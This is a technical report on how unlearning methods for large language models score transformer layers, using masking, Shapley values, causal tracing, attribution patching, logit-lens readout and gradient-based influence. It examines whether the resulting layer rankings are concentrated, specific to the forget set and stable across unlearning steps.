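# Layer attribution scores in language models: how concentrated they are and whether the pattern is stable during unlearning

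## What layer scores and unlearning steps are

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Engineers usually do this to a large language model by training it further, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the chosen text. That text may contain personal details, a copyrighted book or instructions for something dangerous. Privacy law is one motive. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA, which allow people to demand that their data be deleted.

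Updating every parameter to make a model forget something takes a lot of computation and tends to damage abilities that should be kept. Several methods from 2026 therefore first score each layer by how much it matters to the text being forgotten, then update only the top-ranked layers. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes FIT, which updates the top quarter of layers for each deletion. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) describes FOM-UL, which starts with a few layers and adds more if the model still reproduces too much of the text. *GROM* (2026) edits a small band of late layers. Anyone using such a method has to determine which layers to update and whether that choice still holds after many updates have changed the model.

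### The layer, the residual stream and the loss

The models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represent each token by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, which Xu and colleagues use for much of their work, has 32 layers. Each layer consists of an attention module, which carries information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

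Each module adds its output to the vector it received and does not replace it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives this as the reason for the name "residual stream": a running sum that goes from the first layer to the last. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and ignoring normalisation,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

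where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. After the last layer the model normalises the sum and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) splits the logits themselves into one contribution per module. The split holds for a given value of the normalisation factor, and that factor depends on all the modules together.

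This additive design makes layer scores possible. If both modules of layer 5 output zero, the stream passes through unchanged and the remaining layers still receive a vector of the right size, so an experimenter can switch the layer off and see how the prediction changes. The design also makes the scores hard to interpret. Layers 6 to 32 take as input a sum that includes layer 5's output, so switching layer 5 off changes the input to all of them. The total effect of removing a layer is therefore different from its direct contribution to the logits, and a method that measures the total effect can rank layers differently from one that measures the direct contribution.

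The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y_1, \dots, y_m$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before position $i$. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Memorised text has a low loss.

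The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Ordinary training repeatedly takes small steps against the gradient to reduce the loss. Every parameter outside the embedding and output matrices belongs to a layer, so the gradient for these parameters can be divided into one block per layer. The norm of a block (its length as a vector) measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that layer. Switching a layer off is a large change, so its measured effect on the loss may not agree with the gradient norm.

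A layer attribution score measures how much one layer matters to a model's loss or output on given text. The score depends on the layer, the state of the model at the time, and the text.

### What unlearning aims at

The forget set is the data to be removed. The retain set is the data on which behaviour should stay the same, strictly defined as everything else in the training data. Ideally, unlearning produces the same model as training from scratch on the retain set alone. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to match this retrained model in distribution, which takes far too much compute for a modern language model. In practice, researchers use approximate unlearning, which requires only similar behaviour.

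When only the developer has the original training data, outside researchers cannot retrain the model, even for comparison. Xu and colleagues use a substitute from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). They write synthetic records that the model has not seen, then fine-tune one copy of the model on all of them and another on only the records to be retained. The first copy stands in for the original model and the second for the retrained model. For points in the middle of a long series of deletions, they interpolate between checkpoints, and they warn that such proxies may not match true retraining. A short fine-tune may also store text in different layers than months of pre-training would, so a pattern in layer scores found on synthetic records may not carry over to text from pre-training.

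Three benchmarks supply most of the forget sets:

- TOFU consists of 200 invented author profiles with 20 question-answer pairs each, and none of the baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried on it unlearned effectively.
- *MUSE* (2024) tests copyright deletion on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books.
- WMDP, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), tests hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions by experts.

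The retain set often fits its definition only loosely. For WMDP, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers from the hazardous domains as the forget set and Wikitext, a general corpus, as the retain set. In TOFU, by contrast, the retain set consists of profiles of the same kind as those in the forget set. A score that compares forget data with retain data will differ between the two cases even if the model is the same.

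### The objectives

Gradient ascent is the oldest unlearning method. It updates the model to increase the loss on the forget set, with the aim of undoing what the model learned through gradient descent. The loss has no upper limit, however, and Zhang and colleagues show that, as a result, forgetting improves briefly before the model collapses and outputs gibberish. In a simple classifier, they trace this to the gradient of an example, which does not shrink after the model has unlearned it, so each further update is about as large as the last.

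Their remedy, negative preference optimisation or NPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

an average over the forget set in which $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ a setting chosen in advance. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent with a weight on each example,

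$$W = \frac{2\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, when an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.02 and the example has almost no effect on the update. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more effectively than NPO.

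Most methods also minimise a retain loss, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, to protect the model's other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues used NPO to remove a tenth of TOFU, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, although one would expect it to do the opposite. A weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts.

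A finding that layer scores "stayed the same for fifty updates" is hard to interpret without knowing the unlearning objective, because fifty updates of gradient ascent can move a model much further from its starting point than fifty updates of NPO. FIT complicates this because Xu and colleagues switch objectives from one deletion to the next, depending on how sensitive the loss is to the text being deleted.

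### Three meanings of "step"

The papers use "step" and "round" loosely, and a claim of stability "across steps" changes its meaning with the unit.

In the NPO work, a step is one optimiser update, in which the program computes a gradient on one batch of examples and changes the parameters once. The smallest TOFU task has 40 question-answer pairs. With a batch size of 32, a run of ten passes through the data takes between ten and twenty updates. Gradient ascent reached its best forgetting at the sixth update. The forget set stays fixed during the run, and only the model changes.

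Xu and colleagues use "unlearning step" to mean a whole deletion request. This is the natural unit in continual unlearning, where requests arrive one after another, and their longest runs process 300 requests. Each request has its own forget set, and the method rescores the layers before it changes any parameters. Both the model and the text therefore differ between request 10 and request 200. If the top-scoring layers also differ, the cause may be drift in the model or just the change of text. Separating the two requires scoring the same text on both versions of the model.

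The third unit is the "unlearning round" from FOM-UL. A round contains many optimiser updates and targets a single forget set. After each round, Ranjan and colleagues test whether the model has forgotten enough, for instance whether its verbatim reproduction of the forget set has dropped below a threshold. If it has not, they unlock the next layer in the ranking and train again. In their main experiments, they rank the layers once, on the original model, and keep that order. The group of unlocked layers can therefore grow without any new score measurements, so its growth is not evidence that the important layers have changed.

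### The claim and four questions

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues state most plainly that layer attribution scores "consistently concentrate on compact layer subsets". Ranjan and colleagues start from a similar expectation, that some layers can hold a disproportionate share of memorised content.

"Consistently" could mean that the same few layers score highest for every request, or that a small group always does but its members vary by request. The main text of *FIT to Forget* suggests the second meaning, since it calls the regions "request-specific". "Compact" is also relative. A quarter of Llama-3-8B is eight layers, and Xu and colleagues themselves argue that knowledge can spread over several layers and that editing too few leaves it recoverable. Testing the claim requires splitting it into four questions.

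1. Are the scores concentrated? Every ranking has a top quarter, and if all layers scored the same, that quarter would hold 25% of the total. Concentration means that it holds a good deal more.
2. Is the concentration specific to the forget set? Some layers may matter to any text at all, because the model cannot produce sensible language without them. FIT scores layers on the forget data alone, whereas FOM-UL and GROM build a comparison with retain data into the score.
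3. Does a high score show where to intervene? A layer can matter greatly to a prediction and still be a bad place to edit, if the behaviour worth keeping depends on it just as much.
4. Does the pattern last? The answer may differ between optimiser updates on one forget set and a long series of requests.

These questions need separate answers, because layer scores can be concentrated and stable without carrying any information about the forget set. For example, suppose layers 1, 2 and 32 had the highest scores on every text, before and after any amount of unlearning. An engineer could then choose the layers once for each model instead of scoring them for each request, but would still need an experiment to test whether those three layers were good ones to edit.

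## Scoring layers by removing, restoring or reading them out

The simplest way to score a layer is to switch it off and measure how much worse the model predicts the forget set, as FIT does. Other methods restore one correct activation in a run that has gone wrong, or calculate how much a layer's output adds directly to the logit of the right token.

### Leave-one-out masking

Xu and colleagues first filter out passages that repeat earlier requests, then score the layers on the remaining text:

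1. Run the model on the text and record the loss, $L_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Set the weights of layer $\ell$ to zero, run the model again and record the new loss, $L_{\text{mask}}^{(\ell)}$.
3. Restore the weights and go on to the next layer.

The score is

$$s_\ell = \left| L_{\text{mask}}^{(\ell)} - L_{\text{orig}} \right|.$$

The score measures how much the prediction depends on one layer while all the others stay in place. Scoring all $n$ layers of a model takes $n+1$ forward passes over the text and no backward pass, so Llama-3-8B needs 33 forward passes.

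The attention and MLP modules of Llama models have no bias terms, so with zero weights both output zero and the residual stream passes through unchanged. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) get the same effect by deleting attention modules and MLPs separately while keeping the residual connection around each. The two module scores don't necessarily add up to the score of the whole layer, because the MLP's input includes the attention module's output.

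Masking a component can also disturb the rest of the model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) repeat a warning from earlier work that setting a component's output to zero may put it outside the range the model normally produces. The model can then break even if the component has little to do with the task.

Mean ablation replaces a layer's output with its average over reference text, instead of with zero. Suppose a layer adds nearly the same large vector to the residual stream on every text, and later layers depend on it. Setting the layer's output to zero ruins the prediction and produces a high score. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, so the score is close to zero. This usually makes mean ablation more informative for unlearning, since a vector that is the same on every text carries no information about the forget set. However, computing the average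 requires extra passes, and the score depends on the choice of reference text.

FIT's formula takes the absolute value of the change in loss, so it doesn't distinguish layers that help the model reproduce the text from layers that hinder it. If the loss is 2, a layer whose removal raises it to 3 and a layer whose removal lowers it to 1 both score 1. Updating both may be reasonable, but an analyst who wants to know where the model stores the text should keep the signed differences. FIT also computes one loss for the whole request, so differences can cancel before the absolute value is taken. A layer that helps on half the examples and hurts equally on the other half scores zero.

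### What leave-one-out misses: the Shapley value

Xu and colleagues describe their score as a "Shapley-style approximation". The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the layers, and $v(S)$ is the model's performance when only the layers in the set $S$ are switched on. The value of layer $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

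where $N$ is the set of all $n$ layers. An equivalent description is easier to picture: switch the layers on one at a time in a random order, note the improvement when layer $i$ joins, and average that improvement over all possible orders.

Suppose two layers hold the same fact, and the loss is 1 if either layer is present and 5 if neither is. Switching off one layer leaves the loss at 1, because the other still supplies the fact, so leave-one-out masking gives each layer a score of 0. The Shapley value instead averages each layer's contribution over the two orders in which the layers can be added. The first layer added lowers the loss from 5 to 1, a gain of 4, and the second adds nothing. Each layer therefore scores 2, and the scores sum to the pair's full effect of 4. An unlearning method that relied on leave-one-out scores could freeze both layers and leave the fact intact.

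The opposite error occurs when recalling a fact requires both layers, so that the loss is 1 with both and 5 otherwise. Leave-one-out masking then gives each layer a score of 4, which counts the same effect twice. Each layer's Shapley value is again 2.

Leave-one-out masking keeps only the term of the Shapley sum in which $S$ contains every other layer, which has a weight of $1/n$, or 1/32 in Llama-3-8B. Apart from the sign, the two scores are guaranteed to agree only if each layer's effect does not depend on which other layers are present.

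An exact calculation for 32 layers would require about 4.3 billion runs, one for each subset. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi treat each attention module and each MLP as a player, which makes 64 players in Llama-3-8B, and measure performance by accuracy on question-answering tasks. They then take two shortcuts:

- They remove at most four modules at a time. A model that has lost many modules guesses at random, so losing one more makes almost no difference. Skipping these cases inflates the values, but they argue that the order of the layers stays correct.
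- They sample only consecutive modules, on the grounds that distant modules interact weakly.

This leaves about 250 runs by their formula. Both shortcuts are riskier for unlearning. If layers 8 and 20 hold the same fact, the procedure never removes both together, so it misses the redundancy just as leave-one-out masking does. The random-guessing argument also relies on accuracy, which cannot fall much below chance, whereas the loss has no upper limit and can still change a lot when one more module is removed from a broken model.

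### Causal tracing and activation patching

Causal tracing starts from a failed prediction and tests which internal states can repair it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it to find where GPT models recall facts. It uses three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter stores every hidden state.
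2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, and the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but the experimenter overwrites the state at one token and one layer with its clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

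If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs, the total effect of the corruption is $P - P_*$. The indirect effect of the restored state $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

The procedure takes two passes plus one for every state tested. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so testing all states of a ten-token prompt takes 482 passes. Testing only the last token of the subject takes 50.

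The hidden state after layer 15 is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers up to that point, so its indirect effect does not measure layer 15 alone. Scoring that layer requires restoring only the output of its MLP or attention module, and Meng and colleagues also report these measurements. In another test, they restored hidden states while holding the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which means that their effect had depended on later MLPs. A high score for an early state can therefore reflect facts that later layers supply.

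Redundant layers score much higher under restoration than under masking. When the two layers that hold the same fact have both failed, restoring either one lowers the loss from 5 to 1, so each scores 4, compared with 0 under leave-one-out masking. For two layers, the Shapley value is the midpoint of these two scores, here 2. Someone who suspects redundancy can therefore run both tests, since a layer that scores low under masking and high under restoration probably has a backup.

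Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. The corrupted run often uses a second prompt instead of noise. In one task studied by Hanna and colleagues, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet". They compare the probabilities of plural and singular verbs. They also patch in the opposite direction from causal tracing, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. This resembles leave-one-out masking, but replaces the activation with a realistic one instead of zero.

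The score reflects only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the "keys" and "key" prompts isolate grammatical number. Forget sets rarely come with such pairs, although multiple-choice questions make them easy to build. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) append the correct answer to a WMDP question for the clean prompt and a wrong answer for the corrupted one. Because the prompts contain the answers, the scores may partly reflect how layers process the answer tokens as well as how they recall the fact. Leave-one-out masking works on any text, including a chapter of a novel, which has no obvious corrupted counterpart.

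### Attribution patching and EAP-IG

Patching every component in turn takes one forward pass per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together with a gradient. For a component $c$ with activation $a_c(x)$ on the clean prompt and $a_c(x')$ on the corrupted prompt, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat{e}_c = \bigl(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\bigr)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

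where $L$ is the output metric. The first factor is how far patching would move the activation, and the second is how fast the metric changes as the activation starts to move. A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass. If each component is the output of one layer, this yields a score for every layer at once.

Researchers often apply the method to edges instead. An edge from module $u$ to module $v$ is the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$'s output. Since every module reads a sum of all earlier outputs, there are many edges: Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores each one as

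$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$.

Scoring a layer from its edges requires combining the edge scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) sums the absolute scores of all edges that touch a unit. Sadhu and colleagues rank MLPs by the total score of their incoming edges. This total can favour late layers because they have more incoming edges. If the modules are attention heads and MLPs, the first MLP of Llama-3.1-8B has 33 incoming edges and the last has 1,056. If every edge score were noise of the same size, the last MLP's total would be 32 times the first's. Three of the five top-ranked MLPs in *Forgetting That Sticks* are at the end of the model, and the number of edges may explain part of that. Dividing each MLP's total by its number of incoming edges would be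 a simple check.

The linear estimate fails in two main ways. The first occurs when the gradient at the clean prompt is close to zero even though a large change in the activation would matter. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.999 and one other token the remaining 0.001, and patching lowers the right token's logit by 10. The loss rises by about 3.1, but the estimate is only 0.01 because the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is −0.001.

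A model makes these confident predictions on text it has memorised. For a single token, the small gradient shrinks the estimates for all layers together, so their ranking may not change. But in an average over many tokens, the best-memorised tokens count least. Using the difference between two logits as the metric avoids this problem, because its gradient does not shrink as the probability approaches 1.

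The estimate also fails where the metric curves between the clean and corrupted activations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) finds a weak correlation between EAP scores and true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The fitted line has a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes to mean that EAP roughly doubles the size of effects. Curvature does cause such overestimates for the outlying edges the paper examines, but the slope is weak evidence of a general doubling across all edges. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation (here about 0.52) times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The two sets of scores must therefore have almost the same standard deviation, and the low slope mostly reflects scatter. Scatter is a worse problem for ranking layers than a uniform doubling, which would leave the order unchanged.

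EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, reduces both errors by averaging the gradient along a path. "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input tokens. The program blends the embeddings of the corrupted prompt, $z'$, with those of the clean prompt, $z$, in $m$ steps:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

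If the gradient is small at the clean prompt but large halfway along the path, the average includes the larger values. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method takes roughly five times as long as EAP. It can only blend prompts that have the same number of tokens. Averaging also permits metrics that fail under EAP, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal output distribution. This divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean prompt, so EAP would score every edge at zero.

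Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small. They used each method's scores to select a small set of edges, called a circuit, and replaced the activations on all other edges with corrupted ones. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task after this replacement. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, though circuits found with true activation patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

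They also found that building a circuit greedily gave more faithful results than taking the edges with the highest absolute scores. So for unlearning methods that update a top-K set, the layers with the highest individual scores may not form the best group. EAP-IG also approximates the effect of patching one edge at a time, so it can miss redundant layers, as leave-one-out masking can.

### The logit-lens score

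*GROM* calculates each MLP's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token. The technique comes from the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix as though it were the final one. Let $o_{\ell,j}$ be the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ at position $j$, and let $w_g$ be the row of the output matrix for the correct next token $g$. The contribution, before the final normalisation, is the dot product $c_{\ell,j} = w_g^{\top} o_{\ell,j}$.

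GROM averages this contribution over the forget data and over the retain data, then subtracts:

$$S_\ell = F_\ell - R_\ell, \qquad F_\ell = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j\, c_{\ell,j}}{\sum_j \alpha_j}, \qquad R_\ell = \frac{\sum_i c_{\ell,i}}{r}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the positions in the forget data and $i$ over the $r$ positions in the retain data. The weight $\alpha_j$ is 1 minus the ratio of the token's frequency in the retain data to its frequency in the forget data, with a minimum of 0. For example, a name that makes up 0.1% of forget tokens and 0.02% of retain tokens has a weight of 0.8, while a word equally common in both has a weight of 0.

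GROM scores all layers with one forward pass over each data set. It then selects the run of adjacent layers with the highest average score, so the layers it edits form a compact band regardless of how the scores are distributed.

Subtracting $R_\ell$ makes the score more specific to the forget set than FIT's, but the two averages weight tokens differently. $F_\ell$ gives most weight to words that are distinctive of the forget set, such as names, while $R_\ell$ counts every retain token equally, including "the" and "of". A layer that generally promotes names over common words could therefore score highly without storing anything about the particular names in the forget set. Weighting the retain tokens similarly would make the comparison fairer. The score also omits the other tokens' logits, even though raising one token's logit leaves its probability unchanged if the others rise by the same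 amount.

Direct readout favours late layers because it leaves out a layer's effects through later layers. The last layer's whole effect on the logits is direct, since no layers follow it. An early layer mostly writes information that later layers read and transform, and the dot product with $w_g$ does not include this indirect effect.

For the Space Needle prompt, Meng and colleagues propose that middle MLPs recall the fact at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Seattle". The correct next token after the subject is "is", so a logit-lens score at that position would measure how much the middle MLPs promote "is" and miss the information about Seattle. It would also miss the attention modules that copy this information, because GROM scores only MLPs. If this account is right, causal tracing and the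 logit lens would both be correct even though they point to different layers for the same fact.

Direct contributions are a reasonable score for GROM to use on text-generation benchmarks, because its edit there pushes an MLP's output away from the forget tokens. The score is less suitable as evidence of where a model stores knowledge.

| Method | Passes for $n$ layers | What the score measures | Main weakness |
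|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out masking | $n+1$ forward | Change in loss when one layer outputs zero | Misses facts that several layers hold |
| Exact Shapley value | $2^n$ forward | Average gain from adding a layer to each possible set of others | Far too expensive |
| Causal tracing at one token | $n+2$ forward per prompt | How much one clean state repairs a corrupted run | A hidden state includes the output of all earlier layers |
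| Activation patching with paired prompts | $n+2$ forward per pair | Effect of swapping one layer's activation | Needs a matching corrupted prompt |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward per pair | Linear estimate of each patch | Underestimates effects where predictions are confident |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | About 5 times attribution patching | Estimate for each edge, averaged along a path | Summing incoming edges favours late layers |
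| GROM's logit-lens score | 1 forward over each data set | Direct push towards forget tokens, minus that towards retain tokens | Leaves out effects through later layers |

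## Scoring layers by gradients and influence functions

Masking and patching change a layer's output, whereas unlearning changes its weights. Several methods therefore score a layer by the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights:

$$I_f(\ell) = \lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L_f(\theta) \rVert_2,$$

where $\theta^{(\ell)}$ are the weights of layer $\ell$ and $L_f$ is the prediction loss on the forget set. One forward and one backward pass yield the scores of all layers, far fewer than masking needs.

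### What a gradient norm measures

If a small update moves one layer's weights by a distance $\rho$, the loss changes by at most about $\rho$ times the norm of that layer's gradient. It changes by that much only if the update is parallel to the gradient. With a norm of 2.0 and a step of 0.01, the loss can rise by at most about 0.02.

The layer with the largest gradient norm may not be the one where the model stores the text. Suppose the MLP in layer 12 supplies the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. A small change to the weights of layer 30 might directly lower the logit of "Seattle", so layer 30 could have a large gradient norm without storing the fact. Editing layer 30 would raise the loss but leave the fact in layer 12, where a different prompt might still retrieve it.

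A layer that stores the text can also have a small gradient norm because, as in attribution patching, confidently predicted tokens contribute little to the gradient. When a text is only partly memorised, the norm mostly reflects the passages the model predicts least well. The norm tends to rise as unlearning lowers the probabilities of the text's tokens.

Opposite effects on different passages can also cancel out, as in FIT's score. Averaging the norms of the separate gradients avoids this but requires one backward pass per passage.

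### The forget-to-retain ratio

A layer that strongly affects the forget loss may affect the retain loss just as strongly. FOM-UL therefore divides one gradient norm by the other:

$$\mathrm{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{I_f(\ell)}{I_r(\ell) + \varepsilon},$$

where $I_r$ is the norm on the retain set and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ranjan and colleagues also switch off each layer in turn and recompute the probability of the model's top next token, but they use this only as a diagnostic. The ratio alone determines the ranking.

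Suppose layer A has a gradient norm of 0.10 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set, while layer B has norms of 2.0 and 1.0. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, A scores 5 and B scores 2, so A ranks higher although B's forget gradient is twenty times as large. A step of 0.01 raises the forget loss by up to 0.001 in A and 0.02 in B. To reach 0.02, A needs a step of 0.2, which changes the retain loss by up to 0.004, compared with 0.01 for B. Editing A therefore has a smaller maximum effect on the retain loss for the same forget-loss increase, provided that the linear approximation still holds over a step twenty times as long.

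Ranjan and colleagues justify the ratio with a lemma that presents it as the best greedy criterion for choosing $k$ layers. Their proof gives every layer the same maximum step $\rho$, bounds the changes in forget loss and retain loss by $\rho$ times the corresponding norms, and takes the ratio of the two bounds. But with equal maximum steps, ranking by ratio can select the wrong layer. Suppose the method may update only one layer, by at most 0.01, and the retain loss may change by at most 0.01. Layer B stays within both limits and produces up to twenty times as much forgetting as layer A, which the ratio favors. Ranking by ratio is the best strategy when the only limit besides $\rho$ is on total damage to the retain loss, so that any number of layers may change. FOM-UL starts with only a few layers, so the raw norms matter too.

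This concern matters in practice because FOM-UL uses AdamW, which rescales its updates so that each weight initially moves by roughly the same amount, however small its gradient. Two layers of equal size therefore move about equally far per update, and A would need many more updates than B. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report both norms.

### Adding the angle between the gradients

The norms contain no information about direction. For a step of length $\rho$ along the forget gradient, the retain loss changes by about

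$$\Delta L_r \approx \rho\, \lVert g_r \rVert \cos\varphi,$$

where $g_r$ is the layer's retain gradient and $\varphi$ is the angle between it and the forget gradient. Suppose layers C and D both have a forget norm of 2 and a retain norm of 1, so both have a ratio of 2. In C the two gradients are perpendicular, and a step of 0.01 raises the forget loss by 0.02 without changing the retain loss. In D they point the same way, and the same step also raises the retain loss by 0.01. FOM-UL's lemma assumes that updates barely affect the retain loss, but the ratio cannot distinguish C, where this is easy to achieve, from D. Training on the retain set at the same time, as FOM-UL does, may repair some of the damage.

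Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, measure the angle directly. Their method, SLUG, computes two scores:

$$\mathrm{Importance}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert g_f \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta^{(\ell)} \rVert_2}, \qquad \mathrm{Alignment}(\ell) = \cos(g_f, g_r),$$

where $g_f$ is the forget gradient. SLUG looks for high importance and low alignment. It keeps the candidates on the Pareto front, which are those that no other candidate beats on one score without losing on the other. It then edits a single candidate along a gradient computed once, and uses a binary search to find the step size. Cai and colleagues aim for gradients that are nearly perpendicular. To first order, a negative cosine would be better still, because raising the forget loss would then lower the retain loss, so it is worth recording the sign.

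They apply the scores to single weight matrices, which they call layers, although a transformer layer contains several matrices. Their main tests use CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. When they removed one person's identity from it, the Pareto front for the image encoder included matrices from transformer layers 5, 6, 7 and 11, counting from 0. The front for the text encoder included matrices from layers 0, 1, 7 and 11. The best candidates were thus spread across the network.

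SLUG reduced CLIP's accuracy on the removed identity from 73% to zero. Accuracy on a set of celebrity faces fell from 61.4% to 58.3%, and accuracy on general images barely changed. Gradient ascent on the whole model, at the lower of two learning rates, also reached zero on the removed identity but left celebrity accuracy at 53.9%. This comparison does not isolate the value of the alignment score, because SLUG edited one matrix instead of the whole model and tuned its step size on 5% of the test set, while gradient ascent used fixed learning rates. A direct test would edit matrices with similar importance but different alignment. The forget loss in these experiments measures how well an image matches a caption, so the results may not carry over to next-token prediction. *RAZOR* (2026) combines a forget-to-retain ratio with alignment and edits several layers or attention heads, but it also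 deals with vision and image-generation models.

### WAGLE: scoring single weights

FOM-UL and SLUG take the gradients of the model as it stands. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, try to account for how the other weights would readjust to protect performance on the retain set. They give every weight a multiplier, normally 1, and score the weight by how the forget loss responds when its multiplier changes. This leads to a two-level optimisation problem:

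$$\text{find}\quad L_f(\epsilon \odot \theta^*(\epsilon)) - L_f(\theta^*(\mathbf{1})) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta L_r(\epsilon \odot \theta).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the list of multipliers, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in $\epsilon$. The lower level, on the right, refits the weights to minimise the retain loss after the multipliers have changed. The upper level then measures how much the forget loss has changed.

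Refitting the model for every weight is impossible, so Jia and colleagues use a derivative to estimate how the fitted weights respond. The calculation requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. They replace the Hessian with a constant $\gamma$ times the identity matrix and, for a small change to weight $i$, obtain

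$$S_i \propto \theta_i\, g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i}.$$

The first term estimates how the forget loss responds to scaling the weight up or down. It favours large weights, whereas SLUG's importance score divides by the size of the weights and so favours layers with small ones. The second term adjusts for the retain set.

The derivation has a serious gap. If a multiplier changes from 1 to 1.01, the lower level can divide the underlying weight by 1.01, which restores the original model and leaves the forget loss unchanged. If the original model is at an isolated minimum of the retain loss, this holds for every weight and every small change, so the exact scores would all be zero. The published scores are not zero because the approximation leaves out this compensation. It is safer to treat the formula as a heuristic and judge it by its results.

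The choice of $\gamma$ can change what the formula measures. Jia and colleagues use $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and WMDP, but $10^4$ for removing the Harry Potter books. For a weight of 0.02 and a retain gradient of $10^{-6}$, the small $\gamma$ makes the retain term fifty times larger than the first term, so the score is roughly proportional to the product of the two gradients. The large $\gamma$ makes the retain term negligible, so the score is roughly the weight times its forget gradient. A difference in layer patterns between the Harry Potter task and the other two could therefore come from the score as much as from the data.

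They choose a small value for TOFU because its retain set resembles the training data, so the model is already near a minimum of the retain loss and the retain gradients are small. FOM-UL's ratio would divide by these small gradients, so a little noise in them can change the ranking.

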